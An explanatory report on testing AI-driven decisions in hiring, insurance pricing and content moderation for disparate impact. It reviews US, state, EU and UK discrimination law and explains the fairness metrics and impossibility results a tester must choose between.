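# Testing AI Decisions for Disparate Impact in Hiring, Insurance Pricing and Content Moderation

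## What disparate impact is, and three places where AI decisions can cause it

In United States law, disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or system produces worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A protected group is people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The idea dates from a 1971 ruling about a school diploma requirement for jobs at a power station. It applies well to software because a program can reject one group's job applications, overcharge its members for insurance or remove their posts more often than another group's, even with no record of who belongs to which group.

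Some programs decide whose résumés a recruiter will read. In 2013 Xerox had 54,000 agents in the call centres it ran for other companies, and it expected to replace 20,000 of them that year. Xerox lost money on agents who left within six months, because training is expensive. So it used software from the startup Evolv to compare each applicant with a profile of the ideal worker, which Evolv had built from the job records of many similar people. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013), a short commute was essential, since people who live nearby are less likely to quit early. Xerox also stopped looking at the résumés of applicants who scored in the "red" category of a half-hour online test.

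That description doesn't mention race. But a screener of this kind could still disadvantage Black applicants at a call centre in a mostly white suburb of a segregated city. If they lived further away on average, the program would tend to rank them lower, and more of their résumés would go unread. This could happen without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. It is unclear whether it happened at Xerox, because the magazine gave no scores by race. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report on hiring software, describes an employer that found distance from work to be the most important variable in how long its workers stayed. Distance also correlated strongly with race.

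### Disparate treatment and the Griggs case

Most people use "discrimination" to mean what lawyers call disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Kelly Trindel, of the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, gives the example of a recruiter who throws out a résumé because the name on it suggests the applicant is Black. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against discrimination at work, explicitly forbids disparate treatment. The statute was less clear about rules that apply to everyone but hurt one group more.

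The Supreme Court took up the question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Thirteen Black employees of a North Carolina power plant had sued over the rules for transferring out of its Labor department. Until 1965 Duke Power had openly kept its Black workers in Labor, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other four departments. It dropped the policy when Title VII came into force. The remaining requirements did not mention race. A worker who wanted to leave Labor needed a high school diploma or, from September 1965, passing scores on two professionally prepared aptitude tests. New recruits to the other departments needed both.

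These rules affected Black and white workers very unequally. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, and the Court attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black pupils had long received in segregated schools. The tests were no easier to meet than the diploma requirement. Duke Power had set the pass marks at about the national median for high school graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed.

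The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, and the Supreme Court left that finding alone. The company was even paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. It still lost, because the Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even when the employer has good intentions. Duke Power could have defended its requirements by proving business necessity, meaning that they were related to performing the job, but it had no such proof. It had adopted both requirements without seriously studying whether they predicted good work, because it felt they would generally raise the quality of the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule and had never finished school were doing the jobs well and winning promotions.

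The ruling does not require an employer to hire in proportion to the population or to prefer a less qualified person because of race. The justices said that Congress had forbidden that kind of preference for any group. They allowed testing but required that a test "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". That requirement applies just as readily to an employer that scores applicants by their resemblance to past employees.

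### The three steps of a claim

Twenty years later, Congress wrote the idea into the statute with the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*. Under that text, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a claim has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts from one side to the other and back.

The person who complains must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. (Separate federal statutes protect older and disabled workers.) Showing that the workforce is unbalanced is not enough. Someone who suspects the résumé screener, for example, has to show that it caused the gap, rather than the wording of the advertisement or the later interviews. However, if the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as a single practice. This exception could matter a good deal for AI, where a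 score may combine hundreds of inputs and no single input causes a rejection.

The employer then has to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined "demonstrates" to mean both producing the evidence and persuading the court with it, for employers as well as the people who sue them, so a plausible explanation is not enough. Xerox, in this position, would presumably have argued that people with short commutes stay longer and that training costs money. Business necessity is a defence only to disparate impact, so an employer that intentionally turned people away because of their race cannot use it.

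People disagree about how far a correlation alone should justify an employer's use of a hiring model. Rieke and Bogen describe a résumé-screening company whose model had identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Both may well have correlated with success in that company's data, but neither helps anyone do a job. They want regulators and researchers to reconsider how much weight to give a correlation by itself.

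An employer that proves business necessity still loses if the claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative and the employer refuses to adopt it. Such an alternative is another practice that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity. For the call centre, it might be the same screener without commute distance, provided it still predicted about as well who would stay. It is hard to prove from outside the company that an alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) observes that the claimant would seemingly have to train a rival model that performs as well and discriminates less. Most claimants have neither the computing power nor the expertise, and developers tend to guard their models and data as trade secrets.

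Most legal challenges to automated decisions claim disparate impact rather than disparate treatment because, as Cen and colleagues explain, it is difficult to attribute intent to a model. Some lawyers and scholars, however, think that an algorithm that uses a protected characteristic as an input belongs under disparate treatment, whatever its results. The government's reading of disparate impact has also shifted. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would let an employer avoid liability by showing any rational business purpose, though JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* notes that this opinion is not binding law and that workers can still bring claims.

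### How a gap arises without protected inputs

Rieke and Bogen say that deleting race, sex and age from a model's data is not a solution to bias, and the commute example shows one reason why. Vendors of hiring tools, however, often argue that hiding such characteristics will reduce bias by itself.

Commute distance in that example is a proxy, meaning an input that is not a protected characteristic but carries information about one. A model searches its training data, the past cases from which it learns, for anything that helps predict the outcome. Where neighbourhoods divide by race, an address will carry some information about race. Deleting the address may not help much if the name of a school or a previous employer carries the same information. Proxies are awkward to deal with because they are often useful. Distance from work did help predict who would stay, so an employer that stops using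 it may lose something of value, and the argument then moves to business necessity and alternatives.

A gap can also come from the records of past outcomes. Suppose a firm's managers have for years praised ambition in men and marked women down for it. A model trained on those appraisals will predict that men make better employees. It may accurately predict what the managers would write while underestimating how well women would do the work. Statisticians call this label bias. It is hard to spot from inside the firm because the usual check on a model is to compare its predictions with those same biased records.

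A model may also work less well for some people than for others. Suppose an employer uses software to transcribe recorded interviews and then score the transcripts. If the software learned to transcribe mostly from native speakers, it will get more words wrong when an applicant has a strong foreign accent, so the scoring model may receive a garbled version of a good answer. This happens because the developer had too few recordings of people who speak that way, even though no input stands in for national origin and no manager wrote an unfair appraisal.

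It helps to know which of these causes is at work before trying to fix anything. Dropping an input can weaken a proxy, but it won't correct managers' unfair appraisals or make up for training a model on too few accents.

### Three kinds of decision

Hiring software mostly screens applicants out. Rieke and Bogen describe recruitment as a series of small decisions, from who sees the advertisement to who gets an offer. They found that predictive tools rarely choose the person to hire but often automate rejections, many of them early in the process. This harms people who could have done the job but were rejected before a person who might have recognized their ability could consider them. These applicants know they did not get an interview, but they seldom know that a program made the decision or how it treated everyone else.

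Insurance pricing works differently because nearly everyone who asks for a quote gets one, and the decision is how much to charge. A pricing model uses facts about the customer and the car or home to estimate what that customer's claims are likely to cost, and this estimate determines the premium, the price of the cover. The facts can be quite intimate, since insurers now use elaborate behavioural data, as Cen and colleagues mention. If the model overestimates one group's costs, members of that group pay too much for the same protection year after year, and some will buy less cover or go without. Overcharged customers are unlikely to notice, because people do not usually know what others with the same record pay.

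Content moderation is the policing of what people post on social networks and other platforms. Software estimates how likely each post is to break the platform's rules. The platform may then remove the post, demote it (leave it up but show it to fewer people), send it to a human reviewer or take no action. Removing or demoting harmless posts reduces the audience of the people who wrote them, who may never find out that a post was demoted. Leaving abuse up harms the people it targets. The same group can suffer both harms if the software wrongly flags its slang as insults and also misses real insults against it in a language the developer neglected.

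### Why one test cannot serve all three

In hiring, each applicant either advances or does not, so a tester can easily calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. The natural first test is to compare these rates. US practice has a rule of thumb for this, the four-fifths rule, which treats a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Whether the employer had a good reason is a separate question, addressed later at the business-necessity step.

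An insurer that offers a quote to everyone who asks would pass the same test, because every group has a selection rate of 100%, even if one group pays twice as much as another. Comparing average prices would reveal the difference but little about whether it is fair, because insurers charge by expected cost and insurance law generally accepts that. If one group pays $200 a year more than another and its claims also cost $200 a year more, the insurer has a defence that regulators will recognise. If the claims cost the same, the higher price is much harder to justify. In hiring, a tester can look for a gap first and consider the justification afterwards, but in insurance the justification has to be part of the measurement from the start. In insurance law, a difference without an accepted justification is called "unfair discrimination".

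In content moderation, the share of posts that stay up is similar to a selection rate, but it can be very misleading. Suppose a system removes two in every hundred posts from each of two groups of users. If the posts removed from one group were threats and those removed from the other were mostly jokes between friends, the system is treating the second group far worse despite the identical rates. Detecting this requires someone to read the posts and judge which ones broke the rules. A tester can then measure the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful posts missed. A platform can usually reduce either rate by making the software stricter or more lenient, but doing so raises the other. Because a wrongful removal hurts the person who wrote the post while a missed threat hurts its target, a tester who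 sorts posts only by who wrote them can't find out which groups the system is failing to protect.

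## Which laws apply to a biased outcome

Whether a gap between groups breaks the law depends on where the decision takes effect and, in the United States, increasingly on who brings the case. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases since April 2025, but rejected applicants can still bring them under the same federal statute. Several states also have their own rules for AI in hiring. Most of these states forbid unjustified disparate impact, but Texas forbids only intentional discrimination by AI, and Colorado's new law mainly requires companies to tell people when a machine helps to decide. The European Union and the United Kingdom forbid unjustified disparate impact, which they call indirect discrimination.

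### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Trump objected that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. A president cannot repeal a statute by order, but agencies choose which cases to bring and which of their own regulations to keep, and they have changed course on both.

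In December 2025, the Justice Department cut back its disparate-impact regulations for programmes that receive federal money. The Labor Department sent a similar rule to the White House budget office in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has said it will no longer bring disparate-impact cases. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

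The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, is the most important agency for hiring. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 puts disparate treatment first and moves away from disparate impact, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains. In October, Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reported that the commission had also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record.

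### The argument that disparate impact is unconstitutional

The fullest legal argument for the retreat is in a June 2026 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises other federal agencies on the law. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them, and the office concluded that they were not.

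The office worries mainly that employers who fear liability for a gap will make decisions by race to close it. In New Haven, Connecticut, for example, white candidates did better than others on a fire department promotion exam, and the city threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so almost every employer faces this pressure. It also argues that if the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government can't push private employers to do so either.

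The office read the disparate-impact provisions narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem, rather than concluding that they were void. It decided that a disparity should be used only to expose hidden intent. An employer would be liable only for practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office modeled this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court had just read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

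That reading would change all three steps of a claim. The claimant would have to show, from the first court filing onward, that one specific practice caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices. The employer could then defend the practice merely by showing that it was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The claimant would then need an alternative that worked just as well and was no more costly or burdensome. If its cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win. Finding such an alternative is already difficult for someone challenging a hiring model, and this standard would make it harder.

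The office also lists practices it would presume to be job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements. Duke Power lost over those same requirements even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, which is a problem for a theory based on intent. The office replies that those findings were controversial, and that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination because Duke Power adopted its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

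Even on this view, testing keeps some of its legal importance. The office accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination. It insists that disparate-impact law protects white and male applicants too, so a tester should compare every group, not just look for harm to minorities. It leaves age discrimination aside because age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race.

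### What the retreat does and does not bind

The order and the opinion bind federal agencies, not courts or rejected applicants. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client alert, warns employers not to redesign their hiring around the opinion, because state agencies can also enforce their own statutes, some of which go further than Title VII.

A group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. As Husch Blackwell summarises it, they argue that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They object that the office relied heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and that it offered no evidence that the law leads employers to make decisions based on race. They regard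 *Callais* as a poor guide because it concerned the intentional use of race in drawing congressional districts. They also worry that if employers can presume a selection method is job-related, they will have little reason to check whether an untested AI screening tool measures anything the job requires.

The former officials seem to have the better argument under current law. The 1991 statute makes the employer prove job-relatedness, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour. But the opinion also rests on a prediction about where the present Supreme Court is heading, and after *Callais* that prediction could prove right. An employer that drops its testing now is relying on a ruling the Court has not made.

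### The fate of the Uniform Guidelines

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with a disparate impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it predicts or measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel criticized this system as far too demanding. It counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for one common type of validation study, which checks whether scores correlate with work performance.

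In July 2026 the EEOC announced a plan to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. It put the record-keeping rules on a separate, slower schedule. The main proposal then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The EEOC appears to have voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, but the evidence is thin for such an important change. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), an article on a British website, describes the vote. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers a 2–1 vote on the same day to stop collecting large companies' yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, but doesn't mention the Guidelines.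 Employers' obligations change only when the EEOC publishes a final rule and that rule takes effect.

Rescinding the Guidelines would probably hurt employers more than its supporters expect. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the claim and the defence are both in the statute, so both would survive rescission. A claimant could still offer a comparison of selection rates as evidence without the agency's approval, but employers would lose an officially approved method of proving the defence. Courts may well go on using the same validation principles, and an employer that has discarded its validation studies could need them. The EEOC has also stated that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

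### State laws on effects and on intent

California has applied its employment discrimination law to "automated-decision systems" since October 2025. The term covers software that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes in its survey of state laws. The rules therefore still apply when a recruiter makes the final choice from a ranked list. They forbid unjustified disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. California's law may also apply to jobs outside the state. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about vendor liability, a judge allowed claims over such jobs because the vendor allegedly designs and runs its tools from California.

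Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, also prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. It bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, so a call centre that scored applicants by where they lived would risk breaking the law. Employers must tell applicants and workers when they use AI for these decisions, but the form of the notice is unsettled. The state proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and withdrew them less than three weeks later.

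In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted more general regulations. They spell out disparate-impact claims under the state's existing discrimination law and cover automated hiring tools along with other practices. A tester there would ask much the same three questions as under Title VII.

Texas chose the opposite standard. Its AI law, also in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI with the intent to discriminate. A disparate impact alone does not violate it, so a Texas employer whose screener rejects far more women than men is liable under that law only if someone can show intent. The employer could still lose a case over the same screener under Title VII, which is federal law.

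The federal government wants to override many state AI laws but has not done so. Epstein Becker Green reports that the leading bipartisan draft bill in Congress would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but still let them regulate how employers use AI. Most of the hiring laws would therefore probably remain in force if it passed.

### Colorado's first AI Act and xAI v. Weiser

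Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in May 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, to assess the risks of their systems, and to notify people before a consequential decision such as hiring or dismissal. Its start had been delayed to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The Justice Department joined on its side, the department's first intervention as a plaintiff in a case over a state AI law. xAI argued that a duty to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech because it makes a developer build the state's ideological preferences into its system. It also claimed that the act violated equal protection and the Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can burden business in other states.

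The speech argument has some force for a chatbot, whose product is text for people to read. It is much weaker for a program that scores job applicants, because rejecting an applicant is an action. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court reasoned that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech just because it may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. The Commerce Clause claim also faces an unfavorable precedent. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. The equal-protection claim was stronger, because the 2024 act exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI could therefore argue that Colorado itself was treating groups differently.

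No judge has decided who was right. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might rewrite the act, and on 27 April the court stayed enforcement of the act. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the act from 1 January 2027. Epstein Becker Green describes the new law as a narrower set of notice and disclosure duties, without the old requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. The lawsuit is still pending, and xAI can renew its challenge after the state finishes writing rules for the new law.

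### When testing counts as evidence

California gives employers a reason to test AI for bias but doesn't require it. When its agencies investigate or judge a complaint about AI, they may consider the employer's bias testing or lack of it. Connecticut's SB 5, signed in May 2026 and fully effective in October 2027, lets a court consider anti-bias testing and "similar proactive efforts". It also prevents employers from using an automated tool's involvement in a decision as a defense. Testing doesn't guarantee that an employer will win in either state.

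National Law Review advises employers to run their analyses through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege can keep frank findings from an opponent. But an employer that wants credit for its testing has to disclose it. Employers would be sensible to agree with their lawyers, before running any tests, which results they are prepared to disclose. Otherwise they may be unable to use favorable results, or may have to reveal unfavorable ones they meant to keep private.

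### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European Union law defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. This necessity test is much stricter than the "helpful" standard that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. EU equality directives cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, and the rules on race and sex extend to services such as insurance.

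European judges have also been more willing to make the owner of an opaque system explain it. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The European Court of Justice held that once statistics for a large number of employees showed such a gap, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. An employer that cannot explain its AI model's scores would be in a similar position.

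The UK's Equality Act 2010 uses a similar definition and allows the practice if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion test much less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. The ruling matters for machine learning because a tester can often show that a model produces a gap long before working out which inputs cause it.

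British public bodies have a further duty to consider equality when they adopt a system. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never satisfied itself that its facial recognition software was free of racial and sex bias. A council that buys a hiring tool would be unwise to rely on the vendor's assurances alone.

### The EU AI Act

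The EU AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone complains about an outcome. Its high-risk category includes systems that employers use to target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates or decide on promotion and dismissal, as well as systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The category doesn't cover pricing systems for car and home insurance, or content moderation, which the EU regulates through the Digital Services Act.

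Under the AI Act, vendors of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and examine their data for bias (Article 10). Insurers must assess a life or health pricing model's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The equality directives already apply, so the delay does not make biased hiring lawful. The AI Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a tester has to use equality law to judge whether a gap is acceptable.

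An employer that recruits in several places will usually have to satisfy the strictest law, which in practice means testing for effects, although few of these laws require deployers to test. The best-known exception is New York City's law, which requires a bias audit for some hiring tools.

| Jurisdiction | Standard for a biased outcome | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| US federal (Title VII) | Unjustified effects or intent; agencies now concentrate on intent | No general duty, but an employer needs evidence to defend a practice |
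| California | Unjustified effects or intent | None; testing or its absence can count as evidence |
| Illinois | Discriminatory effects of AI; notice also required | None |
| New Jersey | Unjustified effects or intent | None |
| Connecticut | Existing discrimination law; using AI is no defence | None; courts may consider testing |
| Texas (AI law) | Intent only | None |
| Colorado (AI law, from January 2027) | Notice and disclosure; other laws govern the outcome | None |
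| EU equality law | Particular disadvantage without objective justification | No general duty |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | No limit on gaps of its own | Vendors must examine data for bias |
| UK | Particular disadvantage without proportionate justification | Public bodies must consider equality, which can require checking for bias |

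## Choosing what to measure

A system can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another, so a tester has to decide what to compare before calculating anything. The common measures compare one of three things: how often each group gets the favourable decision, how often the system makes mistakes about each group's members, or what the same score implies about people in each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several such definitions of fairness and shown that they cannot all hold at once.

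### One table and three families of measures

Suppose a résumé screener has judged 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and suppose the employer could somehow find out which of them would do the job well. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, advanced | 350 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) | 500 |
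| Group A, rejected | 150 (false negatives) | 350 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Group B, advanced | 210 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 300 |
| Group B, rejected | 90 (false negatives) | 610 (true negatives) | 700 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. A "positive" is whatever the software is meant to detect, here a good worker. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that is truly positive, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. All the basic measures come from the same four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

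| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, address the complaint that people in group B get fewer interviews. This screener fails badly, with an impact ratio of 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. The measure is easy to calculate because it needs no information about who would do the job well, but for the same reason an employer could pass without choosing good candidates, for example by picking 500 members of group B at random.

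Comparing error rates shows whether the system misjudges good workers from one group more often than those from another. The screener advances 70% of the good workers in each group, so it satisfies "equal opportunity", which requires equal true positive rates. It fails "equalized odds", which also requires equal false positive rates, because it advances unsuitable applicants from group A more than twice as often as those from group B. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, but in content moderation it harms the person who wrote the post.

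The third family concerns whether a decision or score means the same thing for everyone. Predictive parity requires equal PPV, so that a recruiter has no reason to trust the screener less when it recommends someone from group B. Calibration applies the same idea to scores: among people with the same score, the same share of each group should turn out positive. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example of poor calibration from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%, so a judge who assumed that the score meant the same risk for both would be too harsh on women.

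Chouldechova explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, because one group's scores may cluster just above the cutoff while the other's lie well above it.

### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova showed why both statements were true.

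Take a group of N people. Of these, pN are truly positive, and the system correctly identifies TPR × pN of them. For every correct positive decision it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 0.30. For group B it is 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.7, or about 0.13. PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, so the entire difference comes from the base rates. As long as the screener makes some mistakes of this kind, changing the model or cutoff cannot equalize all three measures.

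In the COMPAS data, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants within two years. For white defendants, the tool's PPV was 0.59, and *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a false positive rate of 23% and a true positive rate of 52%. Changing only the base rate in the formula from 39% to 51% raises the false positive rate from 23% to 37%.

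Equalizing the error rates creates a different disparity. If the invented screener had the same error rates for both groups as it now has for group A, it would advance 210 good workers and 210 unsuitable ones from group B. The impact ratio would rise to 0.84, enough to pass the four-fifths rule, but half of those advanced from group B would be unsuitable, compared with 30% from group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the matching result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, truly positive people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must truly negative people. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The result applies equally to scores assigned by people and by software.

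Selection rates conflict with the other measures too. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates must differ unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the screener does no better than chance. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three families. They also prove that passing a finite checklist of measures never certifies a system as fair, even when base rates are equal. This second result is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any remaining difference between the groups' data as a violation, including differences nobody would object to.

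These theorems matter less if a tester will accept small gaps. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues found that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models can roughly equalize FPR, TPR and PPV together, even when base rates differ moderately. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), however, found that calibration and error-rate constraints usually remain incompatible even when the error-rate constraints are loosened. The size of the gaps depends heavily on how far apart the base rates are. If group B's base rate were 0.45, its false positive rate in the example would be about 0.25, five points below group A's. With a base rate of 0.30, the gap is 17 points.

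### Whether the recorded base rates are right

The main objection to all of this is that it relies on recorded outcomes, which may be biased. The COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. In hiring, unfair appraisals could also lower a group's recorded base rate. If the true rates were equal, a developer could no longer argue that unequal error rates were mathematically unavoidable.

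One reply is that some differences in risk between groups are real. Fogliato and colleagues themselves mention limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination when groups differ in risk. If a court applies one risk cutoff to everyone, the group with more high-risk members tends to have the higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates, the court would have to hold some people to a stricter standard because of their race.

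But correcting the base rates may not remove a system's disparities. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS on the assumption that Black and white defendants truly reoffended equally often. Under most assumptions about which white offenders had escaped arrest, the racial gaps in the tool's performance grew. Equal base rates make it possible to build a score that satisfies every measure, but an existing score may still fail some of them.

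Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an experiment that had sent employers about 40,000 fictitious résumés, comparable except for the applicant's age. Any difference in callbacks between age groups therefore had to reflect employers' bias. Some models that looked fair when compared with the employers' decisions had a gap of about ten percentage points once the researchers corrected for that bias. Error rates can be sensitive to such corrections. In a small invented example from the same paper, correcting 40 records widens the gap in false positive rates from 10 percentage points to 31.

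A tester has to decide whether to trust the records. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that the right method depends on this decision. A tester who trusts the records will want to treat people with similar records alike, while one who thinks past discrimination shaped them will want to compare the groups' overall results. It makes sense to find out who recorded the outcomes and to recalculate the error rates under several assumptions about how many records are wrong.

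### Choosing whom to compare

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) recounts that this pattern did not appear within departments, several of which admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose because men and women had applied to different departments. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) recommends conditional demographic parity for discrimination cases. This method compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the department they applied to.

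The same technique can hide discrimination. At Duke Power, comparing only Black and white workers who had diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller, because the diploma rule itself kept many Black workers out. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this included-variable bias in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018). The opposite mistake, omitted-variable bias, is to leave out a factor that legitimately explains the gap, such as the department at Berkeley.

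Jung and colleagues suggest controlling only for how qualified or risky each person is. The tester uses all the available data to predict each person's outcome, compares decisions about people with similar predictions, and works out how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result. They tried this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, and the gap was substantially larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for everything. But the method relies on recorded outcomes, so biased appraisals would distort its results in hiring.

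A sensible rule is to control for a factor only if it is not part of the practice being tested and there is independent evidence that it matters to the job. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) would leave the choice of controls to legal or subject experts, or to the courts. That seems wise, because a developer who can choose them after seeing the data can make many gaps disappear.

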